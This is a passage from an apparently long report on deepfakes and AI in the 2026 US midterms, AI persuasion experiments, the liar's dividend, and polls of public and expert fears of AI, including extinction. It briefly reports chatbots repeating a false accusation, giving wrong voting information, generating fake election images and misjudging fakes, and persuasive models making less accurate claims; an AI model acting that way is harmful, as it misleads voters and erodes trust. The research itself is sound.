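| Whole 2024 election cycle | Not given | Under $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
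| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | At least 220 | Over $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | Over $187 million |

Most of the money paid for showing the advertisements, so it indicates how heavily campaigns ran them, not what the fakes cost to make. The Wesleyan Media Project considers its totals undercounts, because AI editing isn't always detectable. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that 69% of the advertisements the project had found by September carried no notice that AI was involved.

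Not all of the AI attack ads were deepfakes, and some could hardly have fooled anyone. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad attacking New York's Democratic governor in which the Tooth Fairy struggles to find money to give to children. Others put false words or actions into a real setting. The campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. An ad in Pennsylvania showed an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro confessing to taking $5 million from data centre interests.

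Talarico won, as did Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, whom an AI advertisement had shown with a card reading "Celebrate 9/11". Supporters of Republican candidates paid for more than 90% of the AI advertising, and many of those candidates lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). A Democratic strategist said the advertisements failed because they were absurd. A Republican strategist couldn't remember any of them, but expected that by 2028 viewers wouldn't be able to tell AI advertisements from real footage.

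The election results don't show whether deepfakes work. Paxton won the Republican primary after a deepfake advertisement supporting him showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, but that doesn't prove the advertisement helped. Talarico won the general election in a Democratic landslide that many polls had predicted. Without the fakes, he might have won by more, or by less if they annoyed voters. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the advertisements.

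Foreign governments seem to have reached few Americans. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from one another. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read them. Some campaigns may still be undiscovered.

Chatbots could spread a falsehood to people who wouldn't otherwise see it. In October a clip, probably altered with AI, appeared to show a former student accusing Talarico of sexual misconduct. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that three AI tools all repeated the claim when the monitoring company NewsGuard asked about it. When AFP tried again after fact-checkers published their findings, the tools cited the corrections.

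People can also lose their votes because of more routine mistakes. Researchers for a democracy non-profit found that 13.9% of seven AI tools' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in October, and that errors in 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions. Anthropic objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used a developer connection, but the researchers said they compared the results with the ordinary web version's and found them similar.

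The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, tested six chatbots between February and August. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that all six refused to endorse false written claims about elections, such as rigged voting machines, even when testers pressed them. But every tool produced convincing fake pictures, video or audio, such as an official-looking memo about millions of ineligible voters. When testers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most answered wrongly, sometimes about images they had made themselves.

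In October Ahmed's team found that ChatGPT now drew cartoons when asked for pictures of election fraud. But when NewsGuard asked OpenAI's newest image generator for compromising pictures of real candidates, it complied with 16 of 20 requests, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026), and in one case put a Republican candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. These tests show what the tools can do but don't measure how often people use them to deceive. Of 30 false claims about the midterms that NewsGuard had seen go viral since February, only 23% came with AI images.

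### Experiments on AI persuasion

Unlike election results, experiments can isolate the effect of AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

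The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on average. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so studies of advertisements and posts may underestimate what chatbots can do. Tailoring arguments to the person, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

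*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in a second set of experiments. The persuaders tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people, again mostly about British policy, and the best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
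| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to human typing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The people it talked to mostly couldn't tell which of its claims were false.

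The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about lasting changes in belief, but less so about elections, because a campaign needs an effect to last only until polling day. People who talk to chatbots every week could also hear the same argument many times.

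Changing people's opinions doesn't always change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. However, the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed actions most. Hackenburg and Wagner's team also let people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

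All of this comes from paid volunteers who agreed to have a conversation, typically about 14 minutes long in the 2026 experiments. A campaign would find it much harder to get voters to do the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that it reached 2% of voters and one in twenty of them switched to its candidate from the main opponent. Those switchers would be 0.1% of all voters, but they would change the margin by 0.2 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Connolly would have won despite a shift of that size, but it could have changed the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, a margin of less than 0.01 points.

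These experiments qualify, but do not refute, the argument that fears are overblown. Simon, Altay and Mercier were right that persuasion at a distance is weak and that personalisation adds little. They dismissed persuasion through conversation too quickly, although nobody has yet shown that it works at scale outside an experiment.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake, because people know that convincing fakes exist. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. It threatens the use of recordings as evidence more than it threatens any one election.

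In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd at one of her rallies. Jackson and Conroy point out in *Apocalypse later?* that thousands of people had been there and that journalists had taken their own pictures. Trump was denying evidence that his opponent was popular, whereas the usual example of calling real evidence fake is someone trying to escape blame.

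People sometimes doubt real images without a liar prompting them. In 2026, amid rumours that Senator Mitch McConnell had died, a photograph of him and his wife appeared, showing him in a hospital bed. It was authentic, but CBS News reports that some internet users suspected it had been manipulated. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, considers such doubt the main harm from AI media. He told Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, that he worries less about fakes duping people. The Brennan Center's tests suggest that people can't rely on chatbots to tell them whether a picture is real.

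Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's real scandal through text or video, then saw an invented response from the politician. They were more supportive when the politician falsely called the story misinformation than when the politician apologised or said nothing. The false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and they did not lower general trust in the media.

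The result for video may be out of date, because the experiments took place before anyone could make a convincing fake by typing a few words. Calling a video fake was a much less plausible excuse then. Simon, Altay and Mercier think the technology matters less than people's party loyalty and whether they already trust the politician. They note that by 2017 Trump was questioning whether the "Access Hollywood" tape, in which he boasted of groping women, was authentic. Loyalty and technology could both matter, because loyal supporters may accept any excuse while better fakes make it credible to people who have not made up their minds.

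In a 2020 experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in Britain. The fake was more likely to leave them uncertain than to deceive them, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. One short experiment can't show whether such distrust lasts or extends to newspapers and courts.

### Rare events and slow damage

Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election, but that doesn't rule out a small chance of it happening. Suppose researchers had studied 100 elections in which deepfakes circulated and were sure that none had changed the winner. If the true chance were 3% per election, they would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no case, so they could be fairly confident that the true chance was below 3%. But if it were 1%, they would find no case about 37% of the time, and they couldn't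 distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from zero. In practice they would know even less, because they often can't tell whether a fake was decisive, as in Slovakia.

Elections are also a poor guide to the most dangerous uses of false information. A campaign lasts weeks, so rival parties and journalists have time to expose a fake before millions vote. During a nuclear alarm, a single leader might have only minutes to decide. The NATO exercise and the mistaken report about a Chinese ship are therefore more relevant to that danger than Paxton's defeat, even though the first was an exercise and officials stopped the second in time.

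Slow damage is hard to detect for a different reason. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat was a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results don't measure. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends partly on such a loss. Surveys can track trust, but Americans were losing faith in their institutions long before deepfakes existed, so researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from those of political polarisation, the decline of local newspapers and the institutions' own failings. Even a clear effect of AI on trust would not show that society was close to a collapse from which it couldn't recover.

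In May 2023 a false picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped. The local fire department said there had been no explosion, and prices recovered within minutes. The incident showed that a fake could briefly move markets. It is weak evidence that one could cause a catastrophe such as a war, because it did not test what officials would check before they acted.

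## What surveys show about public and expert fears

Most people are worried about deepfakes, and in the autumn of 2026 several American polls also found widespread fear that AI could wipe out humanity. These findings are easy to confuse because pollsters ask three different questions: how worried people are, how likely they think a harm is, and how bad it would be, including whether it would end humanity. A mother may worry every day that someone will make fake nude pictures of her daughter, and think it quite likely, without believing that humanity is in danger. Someone else may think AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone but rarely think about it.

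No researcher or pollster discussed here asked people directly whether deepfakes are existential, in either the strict or the loose sense. A 2023 survey came closest, in which people rated deepfake campaigns and human extinction separately.

### Worry about deepfakes

In *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults about a month before the 2024 general election. Of these, 90.4% were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes. Asked about eight possible consequences, respondents were most often concerned that deepfakes would add to child sexual abuse material online (94.3%), increase distrust in information (92.1%) and manipulate public opinion (91.8%). The figure for elections was 87.4%. War and human extinction were not among the eight, so the survey didn't measure how many respondents thought deepfakes could threaten humanity.

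Far fewer people remembered coming across a harmful deepfake. Deepfake pornography was the most common kind, at 18.8%, while 9% had encountered a fraud that imitated someone they knew and 15.8% had seen some other harmful kind, such as a fake scientist giving false health advice. The share who had seen at least one kind must be between 18.8%, if everyone who saw the other kinds also saw deepfake pornography, and 43.6%, if nobody saw more than one kind.

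People's memories of what they have seen are not very reliable either. Sippy and colleagues showed people descriptions of six real political deepfakes and five they had invented. On average, 9.1% said they remembered seeing a given real deepfake, and 3.5% said they remembered a given invented one. The difference suggests that only about 5.7% had actually seen a typical real deepfake on the list.

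People can be very worried about deepfakes even if they have seen few of them, just as most people who worry about house fires have never had one. They may also have seen deepfakes without noticing, since 66.1% were unsure whether they could spot one. Much of the worry seems to be about how deepfakes affect other people. Although 92.1% were concerned that deepfakes would make people distrust information, about 70% still trusted online pictures, audio and video at least somewhat.

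Americans show a similar pattern. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Of these, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. The participants also rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, including deepfakes, ranked first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job losses ranked fourth and superintelligence thirteenth.

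The exact order is uncertain, because many of the averages were close together, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also found that people worried more about AI's present harms than about future catastrophes. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but on average people were still at least "somewhat concerned" about it, as they were about everything on the list except the possibility that AI systems might suffer. People who were more worried about one danger, such as deepfakes, also tended to be more worried about others, such as superintelligence.

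Clearer Thinking also tested whether frightening details make people more worried. Half the participants read only a short definition of each concern. The other half also read a longer description, which for superintelligence warned of "the end of all life on earth". Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most people may have already made up their minds.

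Changing the question can make a much bigger difference. According to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 80% of American voters in a poll around 1 March 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI was eroding trust in what people see and hear. In an overlapping survey, the Institute for Public Relations' *New Study* (2026) found that only 45% were concerned that AI would increase disinformation, down from 56% a year earlier. Yet 71% called disinformation a major problem, the highest share in six years of surveys. People may think AI has already done much of its damage, or they may be worried about something broader than disinformation, since AI can also make them doubt genuine pictures. The gap between 80% and 45% therefore doesn't mean either poll was wrong.

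WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports on a Sacred Heart University poll of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, taken after the midterm elections. More than seven in ten were concerned about misleading AI-generated political content, and more than half believed they had come across political content made partly with AI. Scripps News' *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) reports on a national poll taken about a month before the election. Over 40% of voters said they had believed something in a political ad was real and later learned that AI had made it. That figure excludes anyone who never discovered the mistake.

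Many people's worries about deepfakes concern sexual abuse and have little to do with politics. In a June 2026 poll announced in EIN Presswire's *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Concerns Over Misuse of AI* (2026), 71% of Americans had some or high concern about deepfakes that sexualise children, and 67% about AI-made sexual images of women. Women Who Tech, whose founder used the results to call for new laws, has an interest in high numbers. But the results fit those of the British survey, in which child abuse material was also the most common concern.

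### Fear of human extinction

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, let people name their own causes of extinction. They work for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and in the summer of 2024 they asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things they thought most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. The results differ from those of a 2023 YouGov poll, in which people picked up to three causes from a list:

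| Cause of extinction | People's own answers, 2024 | Choices from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% (nuclear war only) |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Elsey and Moss sorted the answers into 18 named causes, including aliens, divine judgement and underpopulation, but not misinformation. They based these categories partly on a pilot survey, so misinformation was probably not a common answer in the pilot. Some respondents may still have mentioned misinformation, because an answer such as "fake news" could have gone under politics or "other".

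This kind of question is also a poor way to find risk factors. Someone who thought a deepfake might start a nuclear war would probably just write "nuclear war", and the researchers would count the answer under nuclear weapons. The survey is evidence that Britons don't usually think of false information as a direct cause of extinction, but it provides little evidence about whether they think it could make another cause more likely.

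The share of respondents who picked AI from YouGov's list was nearly twice the share who named it in answer to Elsey and Moss's open question. This is more striking because YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, while nearly all of Elsey and Moss's gave three, so one would expect YouGov's percentages to be lower. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly. An open question is better for finding out what is already on people's minds, and a list is better for finding out what they consider plausible once it is mentioned.

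Neither question measures how likely people think extinction is. Someone who is sure humanity will survive the century can still name the three most likely causes of extinction. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15% but the most common was about 1%, so a headline writer could use either number to describe what Americans think.

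Most of the newest polls date from September and October 2026, when warnings about AI from people in the industry were in the news. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,064 American adults for Politico. Quinnipiac University published its national poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

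| Poll | Subject of the question | Stronger answers | With milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% "almost certain" or "significant" | 63% with "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% "very" concerned | 73% with "somewhat" |
| ABC News and Washington Post | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high" | Not given |

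Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) takes its headline figure from Politico's poll. The figure includes the 26% who saw only a "moderate" risk, a word that could mean a 30% chance to one person and 1% to another. The three polls agree much better if one counts only the stronger answers, which come to between 33% and 38% in each. The questions still differ, because Quinnipiac asked about worry and the others about likelihood. But about a third of Americans seem to have been seriously afraid of extinction in the autumn of 2026, and many others did not rule it out.

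Even so, people considered extinction less likely than other harms. In the poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 54% that it would increase inequality. Extinction, the worst outcome on the list, came last, but a substantial 33% still saw a high risk of it.

The Politico and ABC News questions also don't show how people expect humanity to end. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a September poll. Making a deepfake and designing a virus are both ways of using AI to harm others, and the pollsters did not separate them, so the 52% is not evidence that people think deepfakes could threaten human survival.

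Politics may also be starting to affect the answers. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. In the ABC News poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. By then Donald Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, so some respondents may have been following their party.

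The pattern isn't consistent, however. In Politico's poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Fox News found in March that Republicans were more worried than average about AI taking control of humans. In the Sacred Heart poll, Republicans were at least as likely as Democrats to be concerned about deceptive political content, even though most AI advertising in the midterms supported Republicans. Worry about deepfakes may therefore follow a different political pattern from worry about extinction.

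### Rating likelihood and damage separately

People may fear a harm because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and a single question about concern can't distinguish the two. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked about likelihood and impact separately. In October 2023, 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters considered 18 scenarios. They estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each would happen in the next decade or two, then rated its impact on a scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

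Voters generally thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than experts did. Both groups rated the existential scenarios (extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and an AI takeover of the world's governments) as less likely but more damaging than most of the others. People thought risks such as economic disruption and loss of privacy were more likely but less damaging. If the researchers had asked only "how concerned are you?", people could have given the same answer about privacy because losing it seemed likely and about extinction because it would be so damaging.

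Deepfakes appeared in a scenario about information warfare, in which an enemy spreads convincing AI-made falsehoods to destabilise a society or influence an election. Another scenario described a society that can no longer tell which information is reliable. The researchers calculated how closely people's ratings of the scenarios correlated. People who thought one of the two information scenarios would be very damaging tended to think the same of the other, so these scenarios formed one cluster. Extinction, collapse and AI takeover formed a separate cluster.

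This is the best evidence here that people see information harms as a different kind of danger from the end of civilisation. But a cluster shows only which answers rise and fall together, not how high they are. People could give similar ratings to extinction and civilisational collapse because both seem remote or because both seem terrible. A separate cluster also doesn't mean that people think false information could never contribute to a collapse. Voters, in particular, often linked AI misuse to political and economic risks, and linked those risks to catastrophic ones.

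The impact ratings are also hard to compare exactly because the wording varied. In most scenarios, participants rated the impact on "society", but for information warfare they rated it on "affected members of society", so the group being considered changed, much as it did in Kamala Harris's speech. A deepfake campaign could be catastrophic for the people it targets and leave everyone else unharmed.

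The scale's highest rating is "catastrophic", even for human extinction. A person who thought a deepfake campaign could cause a civil war might rate it close to that, so the two ratings would look similar even if the person thought extinction was thousands of times worse. To find out whether someone considers deepfakes existential in the strict sense, a pollster would have to ask two questions that nobody in this survey answered: whether the damage could be permanent, and how much of humanity's future it would destroy.

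The samples are another weakness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at three leading machine learning conferences to recruit their 120 experts, a response rate of 1.5%. Those who replied may have been unusually worried about AI, unusually dismissive of the risks, or interested in the $50 gift card. A sample of 400 voters is also rather small to represent the whole American electorate.

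### What AI researchers worry about

The best-known survey of AI researchers took place at about the same time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About half of them rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Of these, 86% said the spread of false information, "e.g. deepfakes", deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses.

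Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their results can't separate these reasons. The results therefore don't show that AI researchers think deepfakes are more dangerous than engineered viruses. False information was already common in 2023, so respondents could have given it a high rating without thinking it especially destructive. Nobody knows how many of the 86% would have said that it could end civilisation.

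The survey also asked about extinction, in three versions that went to different groups of researchers:

| Event | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

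These questions come fairly close to the strict sense of "existential", because they include some permanent losses that people would survive. But the last answer is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, since terrorists could also use a system that worked exactly as they wanted. The outcome through loss of control therefore can't be more probable than the outcome through any cause, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The researchers had seen the same pattern in 2022. Mentioning loss of control may have given respondents a story to imagine, which can make an event seem more likely.

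Other changes in wording had even larger effects. In the researchers' combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not have a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues also mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question. People gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other rare events. A median of 5% is therefore better evidence that many researchers took extinction seriously than that its probability was 5%.

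Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down an invitation to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some asked researchers to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not all of them believe. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also thought careful analysis of each risk would be more useful than asking how much people should worry.

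Dietterich's objection about assuming advanced AI applies to a question about how good or bad such machines would be for humanity. It is weaker against the three extinction questions, whose wording doesn't require that assumption, and most of their answers were similar. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made a criticism that applies to them more directly. He later regretted taking part because the survey didn't say how AI would cause extinction, so one person may be estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic and another the risk of a robot uprising.

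Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That seems reasonable, as long as people don't treat the answers as measurements of the risk. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

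A team at University College London took a different approach. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise probability questions for hiding how uncertain researchers are. In June and July 2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They grouped the 3,718 written answers by topic:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
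|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The 3.4% figure depends partly on how the team grouped the answers. There were separate categories for "alignment and control" (making AI systems do what people want), disempowerment (1.0%) and advanced AI such as superintelligence (2.0%). Someone worried about losing control of AI could be worried about extinction without using the word. Counting all of these answers as existential risk would bring the total to at most 10.4%. But deepfake fraud, manipulation and AI-generated junk also had their own categories, so combining related topics would raise the figure for false information too.

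O'Donovan and colleagues argue that their results correct the emphasis on existential risk in public debate, and that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. Few researchers in the survey named existential risk as their main worry in 2024, but the other 96.6% didn't necessarily think the risk was negligible, since each was asked for only one worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in Grace and colleagues' survey, and still name misinformation because it was already happening. Attitudes may also have changed since 2024, as AI systems have become much more capable.

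When the same team gave researchers a list of harms to choose from, disinformation ranked first, as it had when the UK's statistics office surveyed the public in 2023. The use of data without consent and cybercrime were the other two harms in the top three in both surveys. Although the researchers shared the public's main concerns, they were far more optimistic about AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of them thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with over a third of the public.

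### What experts count as catastrophic

Some surveys ask experts for the chance of a "catastrophe", and the answer depends heavily on what counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated how severe each of 24 AI risks would be over the next five years if governments and companies took no additional steps to prevent it.

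False information had the fifth-highest average severity, at 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, had an only slightly higher average severity of 3.49, but the experts put their chance of causing catastrophic harm at 21.5%. The averages can be close despite this difference because a risk likely to do moderate damage can score about the same as one that will probably do less but might do far more.

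The study's 12.8% chance of catastrophe within five years covers any harm that causes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. COVID-19 killed several million people, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage, so most events just above these thresholds would not be existential in the strict sense.

The scale also covered harms that are hard to count, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Permanent authoritarian rule over the whole world could be existential in the strict sense. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such an outcome might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The experts didn't have to say which kind of catastrophe they meant, so the 12.8% could reflect mostly financial losses, mostly political collapse, or a mixture.

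The figure isn't about deepfakes either. Saeri and colleagues defined false information as AI systems "inadvertently" generating or spreading incorrect or deceptive content, as when a chatbot invents a medical fact. They had separate categories for disinformation and influence, and for the loss of a shared sense of reality. A malicious deepfake of a politician would fit better under disinformation, even though many people would call it false information.

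Participants in forecasting tournaments have given much lower probabilities for catastrophes caused by AI, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, partly because one of the tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths. A harm that killed two million people would fall far short of that threshold, though another exercise would count it as a catastrophe. Experts' estimates can be compared directly only if the experts were estimating the same thing.

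The World Economic Forum uses a vaguer standard. It defines a global risk as an event or condition that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. The harm doesn't have to be permanent, so a severe recession could qualify. In the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, experts ranked misinformation and disinformation second among the most severe risks of the next two years, behind economic conflict between countries. Given this definition, the high ranking is not evidence that experts consider false information existential in the strict sense.

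The ranking also depends on how far ahead people look. The Forum's experts ranked the adverse outcomes of AI 30th over two years but fifth over ten. Saeri and colleagues looked five years ahead, Gruetzemacher and colleagues a decade or two, and Elsey and Moss a century. Suppose someone thinks AI has a constant 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. That person should put the risk at about 0.5% over the next five years, 2% over 20 and 9.5% over 100. A longer horizon therefore makes rare catastrophes look larger relative to harms that occur every day.

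### Why the top worry may not be the worst danger

Suppose a researcher sees a 90% chance that AI misinformation will do serious damage in the next ten years and a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone. The researcher should choose misinformation when asked for the most likely harm, and extinction when asked for the harm that humanity is least able to survive. If the question is "what worries you most?", either answer could be honest, because one researcher may think first of the harm that is almost certain and another of the one that would be irreversible.

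This happened in practice among the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, who rated the severity of each risk and also chose the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 by concern but only 20th by severity. Disinformation and influence was among the top three concerns of 22.1% of the experts, slightly more than the 21.6% who chose dangerous capabilities, although the experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophic harm.

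Part of the gap may come from who answered each question. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but chose their main concerns from the whole list, including risks they knew little more about than the public did. They may also have cared about things the severity scale left out. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people about worry, likelihood, severity and permanence for the same harm over the same period.

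## Experiments on whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Critics often complain that debate about AI and human extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as deepfake pornography, misinformation and wrongful arrests. Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. Polls show that many people worry about both kinds of danger, but not whether hearing about one changes how they feel about the other. Experiments that test this have so far found little sign that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. There is less evidence about newsrooms, funders and legislators, who have to divide limited time and money.

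### The charge of distraction

The editors of the journal *Nature* argued in June 2023 that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints two of their objections to "doomsday talk". One is that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion and leaves out other communities.

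Alex Hanna, a sociologist who studies AI, and the linguist Emily Bender also object to the vocabulary. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they call "existential risk" an example of "fearmongering terminology" that helps AI companies direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They list deepfake pornography, surveillance, wage theft, and discrimination in housing and health care among the real dangers. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

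These critics say a good deal about companies' motives, but a company could talk about extinction in order to distract people and fail. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the motives aside and reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies keep public discussion on future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
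2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

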